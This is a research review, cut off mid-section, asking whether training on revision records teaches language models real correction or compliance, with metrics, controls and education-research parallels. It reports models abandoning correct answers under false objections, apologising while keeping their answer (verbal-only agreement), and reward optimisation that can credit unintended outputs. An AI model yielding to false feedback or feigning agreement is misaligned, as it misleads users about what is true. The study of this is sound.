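# Whether training on feedback-driven revisions teaches language models correction or compliance

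## Revision records and how models are trained on them

A revision record is a training example made of a task, a first attempt, feedback on that attempt and a revised attempt, though some records omit the feedback. Developers train language models on such records because a comment on a mistake can identify the faulty step or suggest a repair, which gives the model more information than a grade. The training often raises scores, but it is harder to establish what the model learns. It may acquire a disposition to reconsider, a stable tendency to re-examine its own answer and to change it when, and only when, the re-examination supports a change. Or it may acquire compliance, the habit of changing an answer because someone asked, whether or not the feedback is right. Both lead to better second answers as long as the feedback is good.

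### How a language model learns

A language model is a program that computes how likely each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is, given some text. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating the computation. After its first training, on huge quantities of web text, a model can only continue a passage plausibly. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example using the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has had only this first training, gives George W. Bush's name, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and a note on the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, gives the name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

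Supervised fine-tuning is further training in which the model learns to imitate chosen example texts, token by token. Developers choose which part of each text the model learns to produce, and the rest serves only as context. Preference training uses comparisons instead. A person or another model marks the better of two answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the preferred ones. This training can use the pairs directly or rely on a reward model, a separate model that learns from the comparisons to score any answer.

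In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score may come from a reward model or, in mathematics and programming, from a program that checks the result. Unlike fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce a given text word by word, reinforcement learning reinforces any output that scores well, including one that does so in a way the developers did not have in mind.

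### One record, two possible lessons

In the complete record below, the task, the wrong answer and the substance of the critique come from *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022). The last line adds the correct sum.

| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Task | 505579 + 900050 |
| First attempt | 1505629 |
| Feedback | The sixth digit from the right should be 4. |
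| Revised attempt | 1405629 |

A model could produce the last line by redoing the sum. In the sixth column, 5 and 9 make 14, so the model would write 4, carry 1, and find that the critique is right. A model that cannot add could produce the same line by changing one digit. Because the target text is the same either way, training on this record strengthens whichever procedure the model uses.

The two procedures give different answers only when the critique is wrong. If the critique had asked for a 7, the model that adds would keep 1405629 or something close to its own calculation, while the model that overwrites would write 1705629. However many records there are, they can't show which procedure a model uses if every critique in them is correct.

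### What goes into the training text

A revision record contains a task *x*, a first attempt *y*₁, feedback *f* and a revised attempt *y*₂. The simplest way to train on it is to discard *y*₁ and *f* and train the model to produce *y*₂ from *x* alone, maximizing log p(*y*₂ | *x*). For example, the model learns that 505579 + 900050 is 1405629 without seeing the earlier mistake. The first attempt and feedback helped create the target, but the model doesn't train on them, so its first answers improve but it gets no practice in revising.

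Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, built a reinforcement-learning version of this. Their learner, Llama 3.1 8B, answers a question, a much larger model criticises the answer, and the learner tries again. Training then makes the second answer more likely as a reply to the question alone, weighted by its reward minus the average reward of the first answers. Using the first answers' average lets the model learn even when the critiques are so helpful that every second answer is right, a case in which comparing second answers with one another would give them all a weight of zero. On Knights and Knaves, a family of logic puzzles about liars and truth-tellers, first-try accuracy rose from 5.8% before training to 80.2%, compared with 37.3% for ordinary reinforcement learning on single answers.

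Alternatively, the developers train the model to produce *y*₂ given *x*, *y*₁ and *f*, so that it practises revising an answer in response to a critique. What the model fails to learn depends on how the records were collected. If the collectors kept only cases in which a wrong answer became right, the model never sees a right answer that should stand or a critique that it should reject. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, notes that early work dropped the critique from the context and later work kept it, and warns that models trained on critiques in this way may come to follow them indiscriminately.

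A third possibility is to include the critique in the target, so the model must write *f* as well as *y*₂. *Beyond Corrected Actions* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared this with the alternatives on agents, which are models that use tools to carry out a task over many steps. The agents handled airline and retail customer service in one test environment and shopped in a simulated online store in the other. An expert model reviewed each agent's own attempts step by step, marked the wrong actions, explained the errors and supplied better actions. The researchers then trained the agents on the same annotations in different ways. The table gives the mean success rate over four agents in two environments.

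| Context for a wrong step | Target | Mean task success |
|---|---|---|
| (no further training) | | 42.8% |
| The history, with the mistake removed | Corrected action | 51.2% |
| The history, the mistake and a notice that it was wrong | Corrected action | 52.5% |
| The same | Critique | 57.4% |
| The same | Critique, then corrected action | 59.5% |

Training agents to explain a mistake helped a good deal more than just showing it to them, which added little, and it helped even agents that never trained on the corrected action. Much of the average gain came from one small model in the online store, which rose from 31.6% with corrected actions alone to 58.9% with critiques added, but the full method beat corrected actions alone in all eight pairings.

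These figures are weaker evidence about revising than they seem, because nobody interrupted the agents or asked them to critique anything during the test. The gain comes from better first attempts. In the training text, the notice that the last action was wrong appears only after an action the expert had judged wrong; when an action was correct, the agent learns to imitate it. The agents therefore never see a false alarm in training, and the experiment does not show how they would respond to one.

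The remaining approach uses reinforcement learning instead of giving the model revisions to copy. The model makes two attempts, with feedback in between, and is rewarded for the outcome, for instance with the sum of the two scores. Song and colleagues point out that this reward does not require the model to use the feedback. They note that the objective would still make sense if meaningless tokens replaced the feedback, and that the model "might simply learn to ignore it". In their experiments, the plain two-attempt reward improved second answers but did little for first answers on most tasks. First-try accuracy on Knights and Knaves was 35.2%, slightly below that of ordinary single-answer training. The Binary Matrix puzzle was a large exception, with first-try accuracy of 95.0% against 12.5% for single-answer training.

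Their set-up normally ended the exchange once an answer was good enough. This saves computation, but on the puzzles it meant that the model revised only after failure and had no chance to learn when to leave an answer alone. Rewarding two attempts can also cause behaviour collapse, a known problem in which the model gives its best answer first and then changes little or nothing.

### Where the knowledge of the error comes from

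In all of these experiments, the information that the first answer was wrong came from outside the learner. Such feedback can come from a person, a failed software test, a search result or another model, which need not be more capable than the learner. In one condition of the experiment by Zeng and colleagues, Gemma 4 31B criticised its own attempts and improved by 4.3 percentage points in customer service and 7.9 in the online store. But it had access to the reference solutions and marking criteria only when acting as critic. When the researchers withheld that information from the critic, the three smaller agents scored 7.5 points lower on average.

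Even a single word can count as outside feedback. Song and colleagues replaced the critique with a sentence that said only whether the previous answer was correct. The learner generally did worse than with full critiques, but it still received information it had not worked out for itself.

When a model is only asked to check its answer, it gets the same instruction whether the answer was right or wrong and has to find any error on its own. This is called intrinsic self-correction. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) lists "fine-tuned" correction beside the intrinsic and external kinds, but fine-tuning is a way of acquiring the skill, and a fine-tuned model may revise with or without outside help. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) concludes that gains with outside feedback do not show that a model can recognise its own mistakes. Gains from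 a request sent only after wrong answers do not show this either, because the request itself reveals that the answer was wrong.

Their own tests used a bare request, and the second pass improved the five models' pooled results on every benchmark. Claude Haiku 4.5's results were more mixed. On logic formulas, where a model can check a proposed solution clause by clause, it corrected wrong answers on 17.9% of the problems and changed no right answers to wrong ones. On a set of hard multiple-choice reasoning questions, it corrected 12.75% and got 13.25% wrong that it had first answered correctly, so its accuracy fell by half a percentage point. In the word game Codenames, it replaced its clue in about 99% of turns and its score fell. The Codenames result is close to what pure compliance would look like, although Codenames clues are seldom plainly right or wrong and the other models did not behave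 this way.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, also reports a gap between using a critique and producing one. Its proof-writing model could improve a proof when a separate verifier listed the faults, but tended to declare its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws in them. The researchers therefore trained the model to write a proof and then assess it, with a reward of 0.76 times the proof's score plus 0.24 times the assessment's. If the proof is worthless, an assessment that gives it full marks adds nothing to the reward, while one that admits the failure and lists genuine faults adds the whole 0.24. The model also loses marks for wrongly judging a sound proof to be faulty. Unlike a reward for changed answers, this one rewards the model for recognising sound work as well as faulty work. The verifier still provides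 outside feedback during training, but the aim is a model that can do without it afterwards.

### From 2022 to the present

Three early papers studied models that are now long out of date. At OpenAI, Saunders and colleagues fine-tuned models on human-written critiques and on revisions made with and without a critique, and found that only the larger models improved their answers by revising. Welleck, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Sequences by Learning to [Self-]Correct*, trained a separate corrector on pairs of worse and better attempts, mostly without feedback. On grade-school mathematics, it raised accuracy from 8.57% to 21.26% when it reworked every answer, and to 24.22% when it reworked only the wrong ones. Reworking every answer helped less because the corrector spoiled about a third of the answers that had been right; its training pairs had never included a right answer to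 preserve. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, collected human comments on summaries, had a model revise the summaries, and fine-tuned on the best revisions without showing the first attempt or the comment. Human judges preferred the revisions to the originals 63.9% of the time, but they also preferred revisions made without any comment to the originals 59.4% of the time. Those made without a comment fixed the main fault in 30.8% of cases, against 49.6% for those made with one, so much of the improvement was not a response to the feedback.

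In 2026, revision data is part of ordinary model development. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic has its Claude models critique and revise their own responses according to written principles. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes a reasoning model that switches to grading its own attempts when its progress in reinforcement learning stalls. The *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes records for an agent that operates real devices through their screens. The records contain the agent's error, a teacher's reasons for marking it down, and the teacher's recovery from it. As the agent stops making easy mistakes, the new records concentrate on the hard ones. Programming agents also generate revision data as they work. In an example from Tayal and colleagues, an agent changes a program, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again, and its successful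 and failed attempts later become preference data for training.

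## How correction differs from compliance, and how to measure the difference

A model may change its output after feedback because it is correcting an error, as when a programming agent reads a failed test and repairs its code, or because it is complying, as when it gives up a right answer because a user asked whether it was sure. The change alone doesn't show which happened, so the definitions of correction and compliance have to refer to what the model would have done with different feedback.

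A complying model changes its answer because someone asked, and would change it just as readily if the objection were false. A model disposed to reconsider changes its answer when, and only when, its own re-examination supports a change. Models that never change their answers and models that always do both fail this standard.

Compliance covers only changed outputs, including changes that happen to be improvements. It differs from error, because complying with good feedback gives good answers. It also differs from sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user, or yielding to a user's objection, at the expense of accuracy. Other work uses "sycophancy" more broadly. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and found the word applied to anything from accepting a false claim to praising the user's character. SycEval, a benchmark that scripts objections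 to a model's answers, classifies changes from wrong to right as "progressive" sycophancy.

### What Kelman's three processes contribute

Social psychology has an older version of this distinction. *Compliance, identification, and internalization* (Kelman, 1958) separated three ways in which people accept influence, and *Interests, Relationships, Identities* (Kelman, 2006) restated them. In compliance, a person goes along to gain a reward or approval, or to avoid punishment or disapproval. In identification, the person wants to maintain a relationship that is part of how they see themselves, or to be like the other person. In internalisation, the person accepts the new behaviour because it fits their values.

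Kelman tested these claims about motives through behaviour. Black first-year college students heard one of four recorded interviews about an aspect of the US Supreme Court's 1954 ruling on school segregation. The speaker came across as someone with control over rewards and punishments, as attractive, as credible, or, for the control group, as none of these. The students then filled in three questionnaires: one under the speaker's surveillance, one with the speaker only brought to mind, and one with neither. Students who heard the powerful speaker showed a changed attitude only under surveillance. Those who heard the attractive speaker showed it when the speaker was on their minds, and those who heard the credible speaker showed it in all three settings.

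Researchers can apply Kelman's method to language models by changing the circumstances and seeing whether the behaviour persists. The motives do not carry over, because nobody has established that a model wants approval. Ye and colleagues treat sycophancy as a pattern in outputs because researchers usually cannot observe intent.

| Process | When the new behaviour appears in people | What to vary with a model |
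|---|---|---|
| Compliance | When the influencing person can observe it | Whether anyone requests a revision or mentions a later check |
| Identification | When the relationship with that person is on their mind | Who supplies the feedback, with its content unchanged |
| Internalisation | Whenever the values behind it are relevant | Whether the task calls for checking, with no request and no critic |

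The analogy is loosest for identification, but *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of that kind. Models that had answered a question wrongly received a note containing evidence for the right answer, presented either as a reference or, with the same content, as the user's opinion. All four models corrected fewer answers when the note was presented as the user's opinion. Averaged over four datasets, the correction rate fell from 60.7% to 53.9% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 59.8% to 44.7% for Gemma 3 4B.

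A model that has internalised revising has not necessarily learned to reconsider its work. A person can internalise a bad rule, and a model could learn to alter whatever it rereads, unprompted and regardless of whether the change helps. Kelman's scheme concerns how independent a behaviour is of the person who induced it, not whether the behaviour is good.

### A disposition shows only across situations

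A model's disposition to reconsider, like the brittleness of glass, concerns what would happen in a wide range of conditions, so one improved answer is weak evidence for it. Obeying the feedback, copying from it or getting lucky on a second attempt can also improve an answer, just as a heavy enough hammer can break things that are not brittle.

One unchanged answer doesn't show much either, because models usually choose their tokens partly at random and can reply differently to the same challenge. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, point out that a model that gives in on 20% of draws will still keep its answer in its single most likely reply. A test that records only that reply would show the model never giving in, so they drew 20 replies to each question instead.

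A correction rate does not describe a model in general, even when it is measured on hundreds of questions. In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) had Llama 3.2 and Mistral each solve 500 arithmetic problems, then solve them again after reading the other model's worked solutions. Llama 3.2 corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but changed 114 of its 419 right answers to wrong ones. Mistral corrected 263 of 327 wrong answers and changed only 10 of 173 right ones to wrong. These rates apply only to the combination of model, instruction, supplied information and task set that was tested, and Reitich adds that they do not show why an answer changed. To find evidence of a disposition, researchers have to vary that combination and measure how the rates change.

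The most direct prediction is that a model that has learned correction should change its answer more often after right feedback than after wrong feedback. Selectivity is the first rate minus the second, and it is zero for pure compliance, however often the model changes its answer. *SycoBench-600* (Sinha, 2026) tested seven assistants on accepting correct suggestions and resisting incorrect ones, and found that willingness to update does not by itself imply selectivity. In Gupta and colleagues' results, for example, Qwen3-4B accepted far fewer corrections than Qwen2.5-3B but was more selective. When the user named an answer, Qwen2.5-3B adopted it in 77.8% of draws if it was right and 43.5% if it was wrong, a gap of 34 points. Qwen3-4B adopted right answers in 42.4% of draws and wrong ones in 1.0%, a gap of 41 points.

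A disposition should also transfer, meaning that training should improve revision on subjects, error types or kinds of feedback that were not in the training data. Kelman found a similar effect in people in 1960, using recordings that argued for a new science-education programme. One group heard a recording that linked support for the programme to groups they identified with, and another heard how the programme served the value of personal responsibility. The second group's attitudes generalised more readily to other issues. With models, a failure to transfer is ambiguous, because a model without knowledge of chemistry cannot re-examine a chemistry answer even if it has the disposition to do so. A fair test therefore uses subjects in which the model can already tell right answers from wrong ones.

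A model that re-examines its work should also change the part that was wrong, while one that only complies may make any change that looks like a revision. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) reports that small programming models produced a near-identical program in 33% to 68% of retries when they saw their own failed program, compared with 2% to 14% when they received only the original task again. Counting submitted revisions would miss this repetition, so the score has to be based on the final answer, the test results or the particular fault the critic named.

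Finally, a model disposed to correct its errors should check its work without being asked. A tester can plant a mistake in a model's half-finished working, let the model continue, and count how often it goes back to repair the step. Phrases like "let me check" are evidence of correction only if the model repairs wrong steps more often than it damages right ones. Unprompted checking also makes every test that uses a second attempt harder to interpret. A model that has caught its easy errors before answering has mostly hard ones left, so a challenge may hardly change its score, just as if it ignored every challenge.

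### Net change and the break-even rule

Most evaluations report the net change, which is second-attempt accuracy minus first-attempt accuracy. Let *a* be first-attempt accuracy. Let *c* be the correction rate, the share of wrong first answers that become right, and *k* the abandonment rate, the share of right first answers that become wrong. Wrong answers make up 1 − *a* of the total, so corrections add (1 − *a*)*c* to the accuracy. Right answers make up *a* of the total, so abandonments subtract *ak*:

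net change = (1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*

The result is positive when *c* is greater than *a*(*c* + *k*), so a challenge helps only when

*a* < *c* / (*c* + *k*)

The quantity on the right is the break-even accuracy. Reitich emphasises that the formula for net change holds exactly for any set of questions scored by the same rule before and after. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, uses the break-even rule to explain when pushback helps models that have more or less room to reply.

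The rule is harder for more accurate models to satisfy. At a first-attempt accuracy of 75%, the correction rate must be more than three times the abandonment rate for a challenge to help, and at 95% it must be more than nineteen times. Since *c* cannot exceed 1, a model that is right 95% of the time will lose accuracy if it abandons more than about 5% of its right answers, even if it corrects every wrong one.

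Three hypothetical models, each with 600 right and 400 wrong first answers (*a* = 0.6), show how much the net change can leave out.

| Model | *c* | *k* | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost | Net change | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent reviser | 0.50 | 0.25 | 200 | 150 | +5 points | 66.7% |
| Cautious reviser | 0.14 | 0.01 | 56 | 6 | +5 points | 93.3% |
| Fresh guesser | 0.60 | 0.40 | 240 | 240 | 0 | 60.0% |

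The frequent and cautious revisers would tie on a leaderboard, but the frequent reviser changes a quarter of its right answers to wrong ones, and the cautious reviser leaves 344 of its 400 errors uncorrected. If both kept the same rates on an easier test, with *a* = 0.8, the frequent reviser would lose 10 points and the cautious reviser would gain 2.

Real models have shown the same contrast. In *Confidence v.s. Critique*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked models the same questions twice and described some as "conservative" and others as "liberal". On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, GLM4-9B corrected 32.1% of its wrong answers and changed 16.7% of its right answers to wrong ones. For DeepSeek 67B, the figures were 12.9% and 5.2%. Accuracy rose by 1.1 points for GLM4-9B and 1.0 for DeepSeek 67B. These models are now old, but the same calculation applies to any model.

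The fresh guesser ignores the feedback and answers again, with a 60% chance of being right on every question, whatever its first answer was. So *c* = 0.6 and *k* = 0.4. Its correction rate is the highest in the table, but its accuracy does not improve. A high correction rate alone therefore does not show that a model has reconsidered its answers.

Guessing is harder to spot when questions differ in difficulty. Suppose a model always gets half the questions right and has a 20% chance of getting each of the others right. Its first-attempt accuracy is still 60%. If it answers everything again without reading the feedback, it corrects 20% of its wrong answers and loses 13.3% of its right ones, for an expected net change of zero. A model that revises fairly carefully could have the same rates. No value of *c* separates revising from guessing, so a tester has to measure what guessing would achieve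 on the same questions.

Published totals are often too coarse to distinguish correction from compliance. Reitich reanalysed an earlier result in which GPT-4, asked to check its answers to 200 school mathematics problems, fell from 191 right to 183. The model might have corrected none of its nine errors and lost eight right answers, or corrected all nine and lost seventeen. Telling these cases apart requires a record of each answer before and after the check.

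Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* that if *c* and *k* stay constant over repeated revisions, accuracy after *t* rounds is *U* − (1 − *c* − *k*)^*t* (*U* − *a*), where *U* = *c* / (*c* + *k*) is the break-even accuracy. Accuracy therefore moves towards *U* whatever its starting value. After a second round, the frequent reviser would reach 66.3%, near its limit of 66.7%, while the cautious reviser would reach 69.3% and keep climbing. The accuracies Yang and colleagues measured over five rounds closely followed the predicted curves. But the rates are less likely to stay constant as rounds accumulate, because the errors that survive tend to be the hard ones, so the cautious reviser would probably stall well short of 93%.

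### The controls a fair test needs

Including a second independent attempt without feedback controls for the fresh guesser. Verma ran this control on three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder with 378 short programming tasks. After a failure, the model had up to eight retries under one of four conditions. It received the original task alone; its failed program and only a notice that it was incorrect; the program and the test output; or the program, the test output and an instruction to diagnose the failure in prose before retrying.

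The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 56.6% of the tasks on its first try. With test output it reached 68.8%, an apparent gain of 12.2 points from feedback. But it also reached 68.8% with the bare notice, and 74.9% when given the original task again. At 7 billion parameters, the model reached 82.0% when given the task again and 81.0% with test output, a statistical tie. Verma attributes the loss in the smaller models to anchoring, the tendency to make small edits to a failed program when a new approach would work better.

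The experiment tested only small models writing short functions, and the penalty for seeing a failed attempt shrank as the models' first attempts improved, so the result does not show that test output is useless to a strong programming agent. It does show that a gain over a single attempt is the wrong measure of what feedback contributes. The experiment could not measure an abandonment rate, because the models revised only failed programs.

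An independent attempt should also start in a fresh session. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) acknowledges that its request to reconsider came right after the first answer in the same conversation, which mixed the effect of the request with the effect of the earlier conversation. Putting the task and the request together in a new session would separate the two.

Another necessary control is to give each answer true feedback in one run and false feedback in another. Without it, even the fresh guesser looks selective. It replaces at least 60% of its wrong answers but only 40% of its right ones, because a right answer is more likely to come up twice. A tester who always said "that is wrong" would therefore measure a selectivity of 20 points or more, even though the model ignored the feedback. With the control, the guesser replaces the same share of answers whether the feedback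 is true or false. For a wrong sum, the tester might point out the bad digit in one run and object to a good digit in the other. For a right sum, the tester would confirm it in one run and invent a mistake in the other.

Ma and colleagues' main measures test how a model responds to unsupported pressure when its answer is right and to a true reference note when its answer is wrong. This separates social pressure from information, which improves on only counting how often a model gives in. But because no note is false, a model that resisted bare pressure and believed every note would get a perfect score. Adding misleading notes to both right and wrong answers would expose such a model.

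The wording of objections must also match across conditions. SycEval compared objections made before and after an answer, but Gupta and colleagues found that some of the earlier objections named an alternative answer while the corresponding later ones did not, so the comparison partly measured the effect of wording. On questions it had got wrong, Qwen2.5-3B moved to the right answer in 12.1% of draws after a bare objection and in 77.8% when the message included the right answer. Most of that increase could be the model copying the answer from the message.

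The position of a formatting instruction can affect how often a model gives in. When Gupta and colleagues put the instruction to reply with a single letter in the question instead of the objection, with slightly different wording, Qwen2.5-3B gave in 19.0 points more often and Qwen3-4B 7.8 points less often. A request to check should also avoid hinting at whether the answer is right. Stav and colleagues told their critic not to assume the answer was right or wrong, and to report an error only if it could identify a specific one.

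Comparisons between models should also start from the same first drafts. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) had three models revise their own errors on school mathematics problems. DeepSeek-Chat, the most accurate, corrected 5 of 30 (17%), while the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo corrected 45 of 168 (27%). Li suggests that stronger models make "deeper" errors. By the models' own classification, 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation mistakes, against 22% of DeepSeek's. The hypothesis is reasonable, but DeepSeek made only 30 errors, so the confidence intervals for the correction rates overlap heavily, and the models were not revising the same mistakes. Shared drafts would show whether the rates differ because of how well the models revise or because of which errors they have to fix.

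The drafts should include right answers as well as wrong ones. Li found that GPT-3.5 recognised 81.5% of its wrong solutions as wrong, but a model that called every solution wrong would have scored 100%. Giving every model the same drafts has a drawback, because a model may treat drafts it didn't write differently from its own. A thorough comparison therefore uses shared drafts to compare skill at revising and each model's own drafts to see what happens in ordinary use.

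### Hard cases

When a user objects to a correct answer, a model may apologise, say the user is right, and then give the same answer again, which Lee calls verbal-only agreement. When OLMo 2 7B, a small open model, had first answered correctly, it did this in 80% to 87% of cases and switched to a wrong answer in 13% to 20%. A grader who read only the opening words would therefore judge the model much more compliant than one who checked only the final letter. By the definitions, a model that agrees only verbally has not complied in its answer, but the apology may still lead the user to believe something false. An evaluation should record verbal agreement and changes of answer separately.

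Kelman's doctoral research found a comparable gap in people. Seventh-grade pupils wrote essays after hearing a view about comic books that went against their own. Pupils who were strongly encouraged to support the speaker and guaranteed a reward for it conformed most in their essays, but those with a freer choice showed more attitude change on a separate questionnaire. A model's final answer is only a rough equivalent of the questionnaire, because it is another output and doesn't show what produced the apology.

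A model may also replace one wrong answer with another. This adds nothing to *c* or *k*, so it does not affect the net change. The cautious reviser in the table corrected 56 of its 400 wrong answers, but it could have left the other 344 alone or changed them all to other wrong answers, in which case it would not be cautious. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) measures how often the answer changes separately from whether the change moves it towards or away from the truth.

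A change from one wrong answer to another is not necessarily compliance, because a model can re-examine its answer, find a real fault and then make a different mistake. The change looks like compliance if false objections produce such changes as often as true ones do. The test format also matters. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so any change from that answer is a correction. On such questions, a model that reversed itself whenever challenged would have *c* = 1 and *k* = 1, and a first-attempt accuracy of 60% would fall to 40%.

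Correction is hardest to distinguish from compliance when the critic is known to be reliable, because deferring can then be sensible. In Reitich's experiment, Mistral's accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2% after it read Llama 3.2's solutions. Copying all of Llama 3.2's answers would have given about 84%, so Mistral could have made most of that gain without re-examining anything. Llama 3.2's accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4% after it read Mistral's much worse solutions. It did not copy everything, but it relied far too heavily on an unreliable source.

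A critic's track record is evidence, and a model that weighs it is reconsidering even if it cannot follow the critique. Such a model should defer less to a less reliable critic, whereas a complying model would defer regardless of reliability. Ye and colleagues cite a similar definition of sycophancy, under which a model is sycophantic if it moves further towards the user's position than a rational agent would when updating by Bayes' rule on the same evidence. How far the rational agent would move depends on how often the critic and the model are each right.

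When the model can check the critique itself, the source should matter much less. One of Ma and colleagues' datasets, AQuA, contains mathematics problems with worked solutions as notes. Llama 3.1 8B corrected 79.8% of its wrong answers when the solution was presented as a reference and 77.8% when it was presented as the user's view. Gemma 3 4B corrected 75.9% and 51.9%, a large drop given that the source doesn't change the steps in a solution. Llama's similar rates are closer to what the definition requires, but all the solutions were correct, and a model that copied the last line of any worked solution would have been just as consistent.

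## What education research found about learners who revise after feedback

When a student revises an essay that a teacher has marked, the second version may be better because the student learned something or only because the student followed the marks. To separate these possibilities, Truscott and Hsu (2008), in *Error correction, revision, and learning*, also had students write a new piece with no marks to work from, a step that earlier experiments on revision had left out.

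*Written Corrective Feedback*, Meng's review of 15 studies, describes an experiment with 47 university students of English in Taiwan. The students had 30 minutes to write a story based on a sequence of eight pictures, and they rewrote it a week later. Before the rewrite, the teacher underlined the grammar and spelling errors in a randomly chosen half of the students' drafts, without saying what was wrong. The other students worked from unmarked drafts. A week after the rewrite, everyone wrote a new story based on eight new pictures. The study measured the error rate, which is the number of errors divided by the number of words.

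In a study by Truscott and Hsu, students wrote a story, rewrote it, and later wrote a new one. Students whose errors had been underlined reduced their error rate significantly more in the rewrite than students whose errors had not. But the change in error rate from the first story to the new one was virtually identical in the two groups. Truscott and Hsu concluded that success in revising does not predict learning, and that improvements made during revision are not evidence that correction makes students better writers.

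Bruton (2009), in *Designing research into the effects of grammar correction in L2 writing*, objected that the students made few errors in the first story, which left little room for improvement. This can only be part of the explanation, since the underlined group started with the same low error rate and still had enough room to pull ahead in the rewriting. Bruton's more serious objection is that an overall error rate doesn't show which errors went away. The published article included all three texts by one student. That student's most common error, in the past tense of "to be", fell by 75% in the new story, while the word-choice and preposition errors there were unrelated to the earlier ones. One student's results are weak evidence without the same count for students who got no marks, but they show how an average could hide learning.

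The experiment was also small and tested only a single round of underlining. With about 23 students in each half, identical averages are still compatible with a true effect of around half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual results spread) in either direction. The experiment shows that one group can revise much better than another and then write no better, but it does not show that correction never teaches.

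Other experiments have found the same gap between revisions and new writing. *The Effects of Error Feedback in Second Language Writing* (Liu, 2008) reports that supplying the correct forms reduced students' errors in the next draft but not in a different paper. In *The revision and transfer effects of direct and indirect comprehensive corrective feedback*, Karim and Nassaji tested three kinds of feedback on 53 learners of English. The learners who received feedback revised better than the control group, but the feedback had no significant effect on their new writing. However, *Should feedback be direct or indirect* (2019), which used a similar set of groups, found significantly fewer errors in all three groups that received feedback, three weeks after it ended.

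### The dispute over written correction

*The Case Against Grammar Correction in L2 Writing Classes* (Truscott, 1996) started the debate by arguing that teachers should abandon grammar correction because it does not work and does some harm. Much of the evidence came from courses in which some students received corrections and others received comments on content. In a ten-week study of students of German, Semke found no significant difference in accuracy between four kinds of feedback, and students who received only comments on content wrote more fluently. Kepner found no difference in accuracy after 12 weeks of Spanish. In Sheppard's study, students who received corrections came to use fewer subordinate clauses, and Sheppard thought this was because they feared making mistakes. That explanation is uncertain because the difference between the groups was not significant.

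Truscott also offered a reason for the failure. Learners acquire many grammatical structures in a fairly fixed order, so a correction may concern a structure they are not ready to learn. They can copy the right form into the essay, and may even remember it for a while, without changing the language system they use when they write. Truscott called this "pseudolearning". A model would acquire something similar if training on revision records taught it only to produce text that looks revised.

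According to Meng, Ferris replied in 1999 that correction can help some students when it is selective and clear, and that the research was too thin to justify dropping it. Several of the older studies lacked a group that received no feedback. Robb, Ross and Shortreed, for example, gave all four of their groups some information about errors, and the least informative feedback was a count of the errors in each line. Truscott treated the students who received these counts as a control group because he thought they could hardly have learned anything from them. That is a reasonable guess, but the study couldn't test it without a true control group.

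The controlled studies that followed mostly found gains in new texts. In *Evidence in support of written corrective feedback*, Bitchener (2008) studied 75 learners of English in Auckland and corrected only two uses of articles, "a" for a first mention and "the" for later mentions. Three groups received corrections with varying amounts of explanation, and a control group received no corrections. All four groups wrote descriptions of a picture before the feedback, soon after it and two months later. The corrected groups used the articles more accurately than the control group in both later texts.

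This is evidence against the claim that correction never carries over, but it is narrow. The learners had to apply only one simple rule, in the same kind of picture task each time. They may have monitored their use of articles during the test more closely than anyone could monitor every rule of English.

Van Beuningen, De Jong and Kuiken (2012), in *Evidence on the effectiveness of comprehensive error correction in second language writing*, avoided much of this difficulty. They studied 268 secondary-school pupils in the Netherlands, both native speakers and learners of Dutch, and corrected errors of every kind. The pupils wrote emails explaining biology topics to a classmate. A week later, one group revised with the correct forms written in (direct correction), and another revised with codes for the type of each error (a form of indirect correction). A third group revised without feedback,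 and a fourth wrote a new text instead. All four groups then wrote on new topics one week and four weeks after that session.

The two comparison groups make this a stronger test than most. The pupils who revised alone show how much revision helps without feedback, and those who wrote a new text show whether more writing practice would have been more useful. Both kinds of correction improved the revised texts and the new ones, and the benefit was still there four weeks later. For grammar, however, only direct correction produced a lasting, medium-sized gain. The corrected pupils' writing was no simpler than the others', so they had not reduced their errors by avoiding difficult sentences.

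| Experiment | Learners | Feedback | Better revision? | Better new text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truscott and Hsu | 47 | Underlining | Yes | No |
| Karim and Nassaji | 53 | Direct correction and two kinds of underlining | Yes | No |
| Bitchener | 75 | Direct correction of two uses of articles | Not tested | Yes, up to two months later |
| Van Beuningen, De Jong and Kuiken | 268 | Direct correction or error codes, all errors | Yes | Yes, up to four weeks later |

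Every row compares learners who received feedback with learners who received none. Feedback improved the revision in every study that tested it, but the results for new texts vary. The largest experiment found a benefit there and the two smallest did not, as one would expect if the effect is real but modest.

### Why the reviews disagree

Reviewers have tried to settle the question by meta-analysis, which puts the results of many studies on a common scale and averages them. The usual scale is Cohen's *d*:

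*d* = (mean of the corrected group − mean of the uncorrected group) / pooled standard deviation

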